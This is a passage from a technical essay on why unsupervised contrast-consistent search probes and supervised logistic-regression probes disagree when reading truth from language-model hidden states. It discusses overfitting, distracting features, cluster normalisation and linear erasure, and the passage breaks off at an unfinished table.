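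A gap can open over the next few layers because logistic regression on the joined states needs only the review's sentiment to reach the first token, while CCS needs information about whether the proposed answer fits, which may take longer to arrive. Information that supervised probes detect can become readable within one layer. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish four types of sentence construction. Their accuracy rose from near 25% at layer 1 to above 90% at layer 2, both on the classification token and on the subject, verb, object and determiner. There is no matching test with CCS.

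Roger's result means that a gap measured at one token may not hold for the whole layer. It doesn't show that first-token probes have the same problem, since his encoder results were stable and he didn't read the first token. To check whether a gap depends on the token, a researcher can move both probes to the answer token and then to the average of all tokens, and can also add a neutral suffix. If the gap shrinks when both probes move, at least part of it came from the choice of token.

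### More weights than examples

A linear probe with $d$ weights and a bias can usually fit any labels on up to $d+1$ training examples. By a classical counting result, it can still fit half of all possible two-class labellings of $2(d+1)$ examples in general position.

Burns and colleagues' logistic regression for DeBERTa had 3,072 weights, and most datasets had 600 training questions. Pooling nine wordings of each question would give 5,400 examples, still below the 6,146 at which half of all random labelings are linearly separable. The probe could separate almost any random labeling of those 5,400 examples, although a penalty on large weights would make it less likely to do so.

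CCS can overfit too, even though it has no labels to memorise. If there are fewer states than dimensions, the probe can usually make the projections in each pair large and opposite for any pattern of answers except the same answer to every question. COPA's 300 training questions give 600 states in a single wording, two per question, which is fewer than the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA's states. The training loss could therefore come close to zero whether the probe's answers are correct, wrong or random. Pooling several wordings, as Burns and colleagues did, makes this harder but doesn't add new questions.

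Roger attributes the contradictory probabilities on held-out pairs to overfitting. When he trained CCS on COPA with UnifiedQA, these contradictions produced a bump around 0.5 in the averaged probabilities. On some datasets, the held-out loss was higher than 0.20, the loss from a constant answer. Removing the optimiser's penalty on large weights made the loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat, so he recommends more data or a stronger penalty.

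The two probes may also need different amounts of data. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on samples of 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, with 32 random samples of each size. CCS often did well with few pairs and sometimes with just one, though results varied widely between datasets. If logistic regression needs more examples to reach its ceiling, a small training set will make the gap between the probes look too small. A researcher can check this by also training both probes on half the data. If logistic regression still scores higher with all the data than with half, its measured ceiling is too low.

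Another check, which differs from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, is to shuffle the labels so that all wordings of a question share one random label. A probe should then score about 50% on new questions. A higher score suggests that wordings of the same question are on both sides of the split.

### A fair comparison at one layer

1. Divide the questions into training, selection and test sets. Keep both halves of a pair, and all wordings of a question, in the same set.
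2. Choose the layer, token and prompt without looking at the test set, and use them for both probes.
3. Give both probes the same input by fitting logistic regression to the pair differences, without a bias.
4. Choose the penalty for logistic regression on the selection set. Train CCS from at least ten starts, keep the run with the lowest loss, and report the spread. Run the closed-form method on the same pairs.
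5. Fix the sign of each unlabelled probe with a few training labels, then score it once on the test set.
6. Score random directions under the same sign rule and logistic regression with shuffled labels. Compare the held-out CCS loss with 0.20.
7. Repeat the comparison with a neutral suffix, at another token, and with half the training data.
8. Report the gap with its uncertainty, using the questions on which the probes disagree. If only logistic regression is right on $a$ of $n$ questions and only CCS on $c$, the gap is $(a-c)/n$ and its standard error is approximately

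$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+c-\frac{(a-c)^2}{n}} .$$

With 400 test questions, $a=50$ and $c=20$, logistic regression leads by 7.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.1.

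## Why a probe without labels may find a different feature

If logistic regression still scores 20 points higher than CCS in a careful comparison on the same pair differences, CCS has missed a readable direction. It may have found one that separates the questions by some other property, such as the pleasantness of the answers in Schouten and Bloem's COPA test.

### Salience and readability

A feature's salience is how strongly it stands out in the unlabelled data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* measures salience by variance, so a salient feature is a direction along which the data vary a lot. Its readability is how well a given kind of probe can predict the labels.

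To see how far apart these can be, suppose that right answers lie at $+m$ along some direction and wrong ones at $-m$, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$. If the two classes are equally common, then

$$\text{variance}=m^2+s^2,\qquad \text{accuracy}=\Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m=0.1$ and $s=0.02$, a labelled probe makes practically no mistakes, although the variance is only 0.0104. A direction that has nothing to do with the answers can have a variance of 9 and an accuracy of 50%.

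### Two features in one layer

The smallest example needs only two coordinates. Let $t_i=\pm1$ record which answer to question $i$ is right, and let $a_i=\pm1$ record an irrelevant property that is independent of it. All four combinations are equally common. The difference between the two halves of a pair, and the halves themselves, are

$$d_i=(3a_i,\;t_i),\qquad \tilde h_i^+=\tfrac12 d_i,\qquad \tilde h_i^-=-\tfrac12 d_i .$$

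A probe of length 1 along the irrelevant coordinate gives projections of +1.5 and −1.5, so its two probabilities are 0.818 and 0.182. They sum to one, so the consistency term is zero, and the confidence term is $0.182^2$, or 0.033. Along the truth coordinate the projections are +0.5 and −0.5, and the smaller probability is 0.378.

| Direction of the probe | CCS loss at length 1 | Variance of the differences | Accuracy on the right answers (%) |
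|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant property | 0.033 | 9 | 50 |
| Truth | 0.143 | 1 | 100 |

With the length fixed at 1 and no bias, the irrelevant direction has the lowest CCS loss. The top principal component and the closed-form eigenvector also lie along it. Logistic regression on the same differences puts its weight on the second coordinate and scores 100%.

But CCS doesn't fix the length of its weight vector. A probe of length $k$ has a loss of $\sigma(-1.5k)^2$ along the irrelevant direction and $\sigma(-0.5k)^2$ along truth, and both approach zero as $k$ grows. A truth probe of length 3 has the same loss as an irrelevant probe of length 1. The objective therefore doesn't favour either feature, and which one the probe finds depends on how training proceeds.

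In this example, the starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two coordinates determine which feature the probe learns under plain gradient descent. If $1.5|w_1|$ is larger than $0.5|w_2|$, the irrelevant property determines the probe's answers, and each training step increases $|w_1|$ and decreases $|w_2|$. If $0.5|w_2|$ is larger, the opposite happens and the probe learns truth. For a random starting direction, the probe learns the irrelevant property with probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan 3$, or about 80%.

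Restarting from new random weights makes this worse. Among ten starts, at least one will almost certainly learn the irrelevant property, and after enough steps its loss will be lower than that of any run that learned truth. A researcher who keeps the run with the lowest loss will therefore discard the runs that learned truth. A penalty on large weights also favors the irrelevant property, because a probe that learns truth needs a longer weight vector to reach the same loss.

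### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the objective

The irrelevant property in the example could have been almost anything. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, proves this in general. Let $h(q)$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$, and define a probe by

$$p^+=h(q),\qquad p^-=1-h(q).$$

The two probabilities sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero. The averaged prediction equals $h(q)$. For 600 questions, there are $2^{600}$ functions $h$ that assign 0 or 1 to each question. One gives the correct answer to every question, and another indicates whether each question has an even number of letters.

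A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any trained probe and any desired pattern of answers, replacing $p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one produces a new probe that gives the desired answers. The new probe has the same loss, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original term can change under this replacement. For example, it equals 0.04 for a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, but 0.01 once they become 0.1 and 0.8. The team therefore used a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$.

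The theorems show that the loss alone does not distinguish truth from other properties. But they allow any function as a probe, whereas CCS uses a linear one. When there are many more questions than dimensions, a linear probe can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible answer patterns. Whether it can match a particular property depends on what the model has computed and how it represents the result, so the theorems don't establish how often CCS fails to find truth in practice.

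### Inserted words and opinions

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* tested probes on prompts with added distracting features. The researchers mainly probed Chinchilla, a decoder with 70 billion parameters, at layer 30 of 80. They also probed the encoder output of T5 and of an instruction-tuned T5. They trained each probe from 50 random starts and, unlike Burns and colleagues, reported the results from all of them.

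In the first experiment, half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended in "Banana" and the other half in "Shed". Both prompts in a contrast pair ended in the same word. Without these words, CCS, the principal component and k-means clustering all predicted sentiment well on Chinchilla. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. The principal component and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS separated the two words perfectly from many starting points, but not from others.

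CCS can find a word that is in both halves of a pair, even though whatever the halves share cancels in the difference. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains how this could happen. Suppose the model computes a coordinate $c=rw$, where $r$ is +1 for the answer "positive" and −1 for "negative", and $w$ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". In a pair ending in "Banana", $c$ is +1 in the "positive" half and −1 in the "negative" half. In a pair ending in "Shed", the signs are reversed. The difference is therefore $2w$, which identifies the word. Subtracting the group means leaves this difference unchanged, because $w$ averages zero within each group.

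Truth has the same structure in a sentiment task because it depends on the product of the review's sentiment and the proposed answer. Neither product exists at layer 0, so the model has to compute both the distracting feature and the truth feature in later layers.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but it took several in the instruction-tuned T5. The team point out that the probes may have found a feature for whether Alice's word matches the proposed answer, rather than for her opinion, since either would give the same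 results.

The effect depended on which feature was more salient, as the two-coordinate example predicts. When the team repeated the banana test on Chinchilla with a topic-classification task, the first principal component corresponded to the right answer and the second to the inserted word. The first principal component and k-means both predicted the right answers well, while CCS found the right answer from some starting points and the inserted word from others.

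A feature that occurs naturally in the data can also distract the probe. In one version of the topic task, half the texts were about companies and the rest covered thirteen other topics. Even with unmodified prompts, CCS on T5's encoder scored about 60% on the other topics and much better on companies. The team concluded that CCS had mostly learned to recognise companies.

On another version of the topic task, every unsupervised method scored near chance on T5, while logistic regression succeeded. The team suggests that T5 encodes the answer linearly but not saliently enough for unsupervised probes to find it. This is plausible but unproven, because the logistic regression accuracy they report is on training data, where it can be high even when the answer isn't readable.

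### When truth is the salient feature

The theorems don't rule out the possibility that truth is usually among the most salient features when nobody adds a distraction. Burns and colleagues argue that models can learn to represent truth during training because it is useful for many tasks. They also expect few other features to share the consistency properties of truth.

The principal-component results support the first claim. The top component of the pair differences had an average accuracy of about 70%, and its margin over chance was roughly 60% of logistic regression's. If the top component had usually been irrelevant, its average accuracy would have been slightly above 50%.

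An average of 70% can come from truth being highly salient in some datasets and not in others. For example, a component that gave perfect answers on 40% of the datasets and guessed on the rest would average 70%. Schouten and Bloem's closed-form results look more like this than like moderate salience everywhere, with almost perfect scores on cities and translations and near-chance scores on RTE. The contrast pairs also make truth more prominent by cancelling much of the variation in topic and style.

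A failed replication provides better evidence for the reply. In a third experiment with Alice, the DeepMind team explained in the prompts that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. In Chinchilla, almost half the CCS probes gave her answers on company questions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the test on Mistral-7B, a decoder with about a tenth as many parameters. The model's own accuracy on company questions fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described her bias, but the top principal component still identified the topic correctly every time. Most CCS probes were also accurate, and none consistently gave Alice's answers. Truth was salient here even though the model's output followed Alice. The paper suggests that a larger model may represent her view more prominently, but it did not test one.

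Another reply is that although several features satisfy the loss, there are probably few enough for researchers to list them and pick out truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* questions this. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as truth. Neither side has counted such features.

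### Normalising each cluster separately

Clustering should find a salient distraction without labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a remedy called cluster normalisation, which averages the two halves of each pair and clusters the pairs by these averages. Within each cluster, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for the two answers, then trains CCS or another probe on the result.

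In the banana example, both halves of a pair share the inserted word, so their average retains it and the pairs form a "Banana" cluster and a "Shed" cluster. Within the "Banana" cluster, the coordinate $c=rw$ is +1 in every "positive" half, so subtracting the mean reduces it to zero. Subtracting the mean does not remove truth as long as each answer is right equally often within the cluster.

The table gives average accuracies (%) for Mistral-7B at layer 24 of 32. The last three rows use three versions of a dataset of true and false claims. One version uses a plain question, one adds instructions to read claims literally and check them carefully, and one attributes the answers to a careful professor.

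| Prompt | Logistic regression | Principal component | Same, by cluster | CCS | Same, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 94 | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 85 | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 |
| Claims, plain question | 81 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| Claims, literal reading | 81 | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Claims, professor | 81 | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

With random words, clustering reduced the gap between CCS and logistic regression from 41 points to 17. With Alice's opinion, the gap fell from 29 points to 8, but the principal component hardly improved. Few CCS probes had predicted Alice's opinion before clustering, so most of the inaccurate ones seem to have found neither her opinion nor the sentiment. Results for five other models were broadly similar, although clustering made the probes worse in Phi-2 when the prompt gave Alice's opinion.

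For the claims, the prompt's wording affected salience but not readability. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three wordings, while the principal component improved from 66% to 79% when the prompt asked for a careful reading. Clustering didn't help with the plain question, presumably because there was no separate distraction to remove.

The method can also remove the difference between right and wrong answers. Both halves of a pair contain the same review, so their average may reveal its sentiment. If the pairs clustered by sentiment, "positive" would be right for every pair in one cluster and wrong for every pair in the other, and subtracting each cluster's means would erase that difference. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on pair averages containing no information about the answer. The gains on film reviews suggest that Mistral-7B's states didn't cluster this way, but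 an encoder's states might.

### Distractions in more realistic data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The first task was to identify which of two solutions to a school maths problem was right. They added one of three distractions unrelated to correctness. In one version, a professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In the others, one solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

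The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by at most 5 points, and tense by at most 2. The methods included prompting and a probe trained with labels on an easier task, so the problem isn't specific to CCS. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal component when the professor's opinion was present.

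Canavan and colleagues also used statements with two natural features. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness, except for a group of methods that combined many principal components. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers usually matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. In another test, on Llama 3.1 70B, the data mixed maths solutions with political opinions, and CCS separated the solutions from the opinions instead of separating right solutions from wrong ones.

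Canavan and colleagues attribute these failures to salience, but they infer which feature is more salient from the methods' answers. To test the explanation, they would need to measure the variance along each feature's direction separately. Their results still show that distractions can arise without anyone inserting an arbitrary word.

They tried two further remedies. The first trains the probe on the CCS loss plus a labelled loss from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The second combines up to 256 random probes or principal components, with weights based on either their agreement with each other or their performance on the easy task. Both sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably across the tests. The labelled loss can exclude a distracting feature only if that feature also fails to predict the labels on the easy task.

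One result from Canavan and colleagues complicates the argument about subtracting means. When the training set contained only wrong maths solutions, CCS and the principal component did about as well as on balanced data, or better, even though subtraction should have removed truth along with the answer word. When the set contained only right solutions, both methods did significantly worse, as expected. The researchers call the first result surprising and don't explain it.

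### How salience changes with depth

In the two-coordinate example, the irrelevant property had size 3 and truth had size 1. Suppose a later layer reverses these sizes. Truth is equally readable at both layers, and logistic regression scores 100% at each, but the accuracy of the lowest-loss CCS probe of fixed length rises from 50% to 100%. CCS accuracy can therefore rise or fall across layers where the accuracy of a probe trained with labels stays flat.

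Probing a different layer doesn't always help an unsupervised probe find the intended feature. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the prompts included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion at every layer of Chinchilla tested. Once a model has computed a distracting feature, that feature may remain salient through the final layer.

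Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a clearer change with depth. They trained logistic regression at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a decoder with 32 layers, on the last token of affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, these probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an area under the ROC curve close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on negated statements too.

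Two directions account for this reversal. Let $t=\pm1$ stand for true or false and $s=\pm1$ for affirmative or negated. A general truth direction tracks $t$, while a polarity-dependent one tracks $ts$. On affirmative statements the two are identical, so even perfect labels can't tell a probe which to use. On negated statements they are opposite. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained:

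| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | smaller | larger |

An earlier study looked only at layer 12 and concluded that the model represents truth in a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues argue that this two-dimensional representation is an intermediate stage in the model's processing, because the general direction becomes dominant a few layers later.

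They didn't train CCS, but their result suggests how it might fail. On a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, a CCS probe that followed the polarity-dependent direction would be right on one type and wrong on the other, giving 50% accuracy overall. We expect this to happen more often at layer 7 than at layer 16. A probe trained with labels on the same mixture could learn the general direction at either layer, if that direction was readable there.

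Even in later layers, a readable truth direction may account for little of the variance. Poulis and colleagues compared the percentage of total variance along the labelled probe's direction at layer 25 with the percentage along the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it.

| Type of statement | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0 | 29.3 |
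| One negated fact | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3 | 18.5 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3 | 11.6 |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1 | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0 | 32.6 |

Probes trained with labels were almost perfect on the first four types and did well on one-step arithmetic. For five cities, the area under the curve was 0.82. In the arithmetic statements, another direction had more than thirty times the variance of the truth direction, so an unsupervised method would be unlikely to find the truth direction on these states.

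The table probably overstates the difficulty for CCS, because it gives the variances of single states. Contrast pairs would cancel whatever both halves share, such as the numbers in an equation. But using pairs also changes the prompt, which can change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements. Explaining a CCS curve therefore requires measuring salience on the pair differences, at each layer and with the same prompt.

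## What the disagreement shows about how information is distributed

Logistic regression can find the answers in a layer where CCS, which searches for a single direction, does not. This gap does not imply that the answers are spread over many dimensions and that only a probe with labels can gather them.

Logistic regression and CCS both use a single direction. If logistic regression succeeds on the pair differences without a bias, CCS could have used the same direction, so the gap between them can't be evidence that no good direction exists.

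"Distributed" also has several meanings. Information can be distributed over neurons (the individual coordinates of a hidden state), so that no coordinate is very informative by itself. It can be distributed over orthogonal directions that each predict the same label, which is called redundancy. It can also be distributed over layers, but a gap between the two probes is no evidence about this, because both read one layer at a time.

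### Why spread over neurons makes no difference

A linear probe multiplies all 768 coordinates by weights and adds them up. Suppose that truth lies on one coordinate, and that we rotate the space of hidden states so that it lies on a mixture of all 768. If $Q$ is the rotation, rotating the weight vector in the same way leaves every projection unchanged:

$$(Q\theta)\cdot(Qh)=\theta\cdot h .$$

The CCS loss, the cross-entropy and the usual penalty on large weights depend only on the projections and the length of the weight vector. Rotating the activations and the weight vector together changes neither. The top principal component also rotates with the data. Each method's best direction therefore gives the same answers whether a feature occupies one neuron or all of them.

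Some details of training break this symmetry. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation treats the original axes as special, and so does AdamW, which adapts its step size to each coordinate. These details could produce a difference between concentrated and spread-out features, but that difference would come from the training procedure, not the CCS objective.

### Four noisy copies of the truth

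Redundancy might still seem to make a feature harder to find without labels. A small example shows why we should expect the opposite. Let $t=\pm1$ record which answer is right, and let the pair differences have four coordinates,

$$d_j=t+n_j,\qquad j=1,\dots,4,$$

where the $n_j$ are independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Any one coordinate gives the right answer 84% of the time. Their average has the same signal but half the noise, so it is right 98% of the time, and a labelled probe with enough data would find it.

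The average is also the direction of highest variance. Along the unit vector $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, the projection is $2t$ plus noise of variance 1, for a total variance of 5. Along every perpendicular direction, the copies of $t$ cancel and the variance is 1. The top principal component therefore also scores 98%. If the two halves of each pair are $+\tfrac12 d$ and $-\tfrac12 d$, the CCS loss is also lowest along the average for any fixed weight-vector length.

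With $k$ copies, the variance is $k+1$ along the average and still 1 elsewhere. Extra copies make the feature more salient, so this kind of redundancy should reduce the disagreement between the supervised and unsupervised probes.

### A small difference between two large numbers

The second example has only two coordinates and a large gap:

$$d_1=t+3n,\qquad d_2=3n .$$

Both coordinates contain the same noise $n$, which again has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise and leaves $t$, so a labelled probe can score 100%. With only the first coordinate it would score 63%, so it needs the second even though the second contains no information about the answer by itself.

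The top principal component points almost equally along both coordinates, the direction in which their shared noise adds up. The variance along it is about 18.5, compared with 0.5 along the difference between the coordinates, but it gives the right answer only about 57% of the time.

| Invented data | Four noisy copies | Small difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best labelled direction | Average of all four coordinates | First coordinate minus second |
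| Its accuracy (%) | 98 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the top principal component (%) | 98 | 57 |
| Accuracy of orthogonal directions (%) | Four at 84 | One at 100, one at 57 |

The four redundant copies produce no gap, but the small difference, which has almost no redundancy, produces one of 43 points. If we rotated the axes so that one neuron held only the difference, the top principal component would still score 57%, so the gap doesn't depend on truth involving two neurons.

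CCS is more likely than the principal component to find the answer here, because the noise is continuous. With a weight vector of length 1, the CCS loss is lower along the noisy top component (about 0.07) than along the difference (about 0.17). But some pairs always project close to zero along the top component, and none do along the difference, so the difference has the lower loss once the weights reach a length of about 6. CCS may therefore miss the answer if a penalty keeps the weights small or if training settles on the top component first.

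Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls CCS towards high-variance directions. When they trained probes on film reviews with that term alone, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. Probes trained on the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the leading components.

They also tested each principal component of the pair differences as a probe. At the full stop, a single lower-ranked component sometimes held nearly all the readable information:

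| Dataset | First component (%) | Best of the first five (%) | CCS, median run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 92 |
| Cities and their countries | 51 | 97 (second) | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |

The top component failed on these datasets even though the answer lay almost entirely along one direction. CCS recovered the answer, so one unsupervised method can fail where another succeeds.

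### When the labelled probe reads something the model doesn't use

A labelled probe can also rely on directions of very low variance that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. For $n$ training examples and a penalty $\lambda$, the weight that the probe puts on principal component $v$ is

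$$w_v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_{v}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_v$ is the component's covariance with the target and $\sigma_v^2$ its variance. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small covariance with the target by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance turns that accident into a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a target of standard deviation 1, an irrelevant component typically gets a weight of about 0.001 if its own standard deviation is 10, and about 1.1 if it is 0.01.

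Emneby and colleagues trained such probes to predict people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they took the state for one person, replaced its component along that direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. They compared an unpenalised probe, a penalised one, and a direction trained directly to make the swap move the prediction in this way.

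| Direction | Variance along it | Error in reading birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.021 | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 3.83 | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on swaps | 8.28 | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest reading error on the training data, 0.05, but swapping along its direction worked no better than leaving the state unchanged. On held-out people, its reading error rose to 0.38, above the penalised probe's 0.28.

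A probe can predict held-out data well even when the model barely uses the directions it finds. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, although intervening along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. If a labelled probe succeeds in this way where CCS fails, the information is readable, but the model may not use it. Emneby and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover logistic regression, so how often this happens in comparisons with CCS is an open question.

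### Twenty orthogonal probes

The best-known evidence for redundancy comes from running CCS repeatedly. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction constrained to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. When he trained on all his datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. The drop was especially small for UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%.

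So at least twenty orthogonal directions predicted the answers about equally well, and combining two of them often gave another good probe. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a similar geometry for truth. It defines a truth cone as the set of all combinations, with non-negative weights, of several orthogonal vectors that each act as a truth direction.

However, orthogonal directions don't have to contain independent information. A co-author of the CCS paper replied that if right and wrong answers form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries will separate them. He asked whether the twenty probes classified any answers differently, because probes that didn't would be equivalent for his purposes.

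The probes seem to share many of their mistakes. If twenty probes were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be wrong less than once in 100,000 questions. A labelled probe should then be almost perfect, because it could combine the twenty directions. But Burns and colleagues' labelled probe averaged only 89.8% on UnifiedQA, although some of their ten datasets were harder than Roger's. Comparing the twenty sets of answers would show whether the probes share mistakes, but Roger didn't report this.

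The result can't explain why CCS fails elsewhere. CCS found twenty good directions on datasets where it worked well, and its first direction was fairly similar across random starts. Roger also observed that logistic regression leaves about as much information behind as CCS does. If the redundancy is the same for both probes, it can't by itself explain why only one succeeds.

### One direction removes everything linear

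Roger then removed a different direction. He subtracted the average state of false statements from the average state of true ones, and projected every state so that it no longer varied along this mean difference. If $u$ is the mean difference scaled to length 1, the new state is

$$\hat h=h-(u\cdot h)\,u .$$

Both CCS and the labelled probe fell to about 50%. Roger concluded that one direction contained all the linearly available information about truth, so the twenty directions didn't reflect redundancy in the data itself.

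Alex Mennen objected in a comment on the post, describing data in which every coordinate is the same number plus a tiny amount of independent noise. The average contains all the information about that number, so removing the average removes all of that information. Yet the data are redundant, because each coordinate gives the number almost as accurately as the average does. The four noisy copies behave the same way. After we remove the first coordinate, the other three still give 96%, but after we remove the average, no information is left.

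Roger replied that they were using two definitions of redundancy. His examples had what he called high correlation redundancy, meaning that many orthogonal directions each predict the label. They lacked high ablation redundancy, which would mean that the information survives the removal of any one direction. Mennen answered that the second property measures how non-linear a feature is and has nothing to do with redundancy. Another commenter built artificial data with two predictive coordinates, removed the mean difference, and found that no linear classifier did well afterwards. He suggested that Roger's result might reflect linear algebra rather than language models.

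A theorem published a few months later supports that suggestion. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used on BERT, proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant one if and only if all classes have the same mean. The result covers every convex loss, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

Half of the proof follows from convexity. Suppose both classes have mean $\bar h$, so that a linear probe's average prediction is $w\cdot\bar h+b$ for each class. If the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average prediction, so a probe that always outputs $w\cdot\bar h+b$ does at least as well. Projecting out the mean difference gives the two classes the same mean, so logistic regression can then do no better than a constant prediction on the data used to compute that difference.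 Roger's result for the labelled probe would therefore hold for any yes-or-no label in any network, whether or not the network encodes the label redundantly.

The theorem concerns loss and doesn't guarantee chance accuracy. Suppose nine out of ten right answers lie at +1 and the tenth at −9, while the wrong answers are the mirror image. Both means are zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the answers correctly. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, describe this weakness of the mean and propose a median that is robust to outliers, but finding it takes too much computation in high dimensions. Roger also acknowledged such cases.

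Information can also survive within subgroups. If a coordinate equals $t$ for film reviews and $-t$ for product reviews, the overall means are equal, but a probe trained only on film reviews is perfect. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes from the states of four image models and found that the attributes remained readable among images with the same value of a second, related attribute. They also note that LEACE guarantees a linear probe will perform at chance on the data used for erasure, so that result is no evidence about new data.

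### Repeated removal with labels

Repeated CCS is the unlabelled counterpart of INLP, which Elazar and colleagues used to remove properties from BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) to remove gender from word vectors. A linear classifier initially separated masculine from feminine words in GloVe perfectly. After 35 rounds of training a classifier and removing the directions it used, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, although a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies.

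Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender information. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments and found that one projection along the mean difference removed the gender information that INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to remove. The number of rounds therefore depends on which directions the method removes, and doesn't measure how many directions encode the information.

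The small-difference example shows why a classifier's own direction can be a poor one to remove. The best direction for classifying is $(1,-1)$. Removing it leaves a direction that still scores 57%, so INLP needs a second round. The two class means are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so their difference lies along the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves only noise, even though it scores just 63% as a classifier. Mennen's comments give a general formula for the direction to remove: if $v$ predicts a feature exactly, it is $\Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the example,

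$$\Sigma v=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Schouten and Bloem make a related distinction between the direction that best separates two classes and the direction in which a state must move to change class. The two coincide only if the feature is uncorrelated with others, so we can't count the ways a model represents truth by counting the directions that separate the classes well.

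INLP's extra rounds also had a side effect in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, raising the correlation between the word vectors and human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvement by adding random projections to their single targeted one, so the improvement didn't come from removing more gender information.

### Redundant dimensions in BERT

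In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) give more direct evidence about neurons. They fine-tuned BERT-base on eight language tasks with a new output layer that took the classification token's final state as input. At test time, they kept only two of the state's 768 coordinates, without retraining the output layer. They tried many random pairs and chose the best using separate data.

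| Task | All 768 coordinates | Best two coordinates | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
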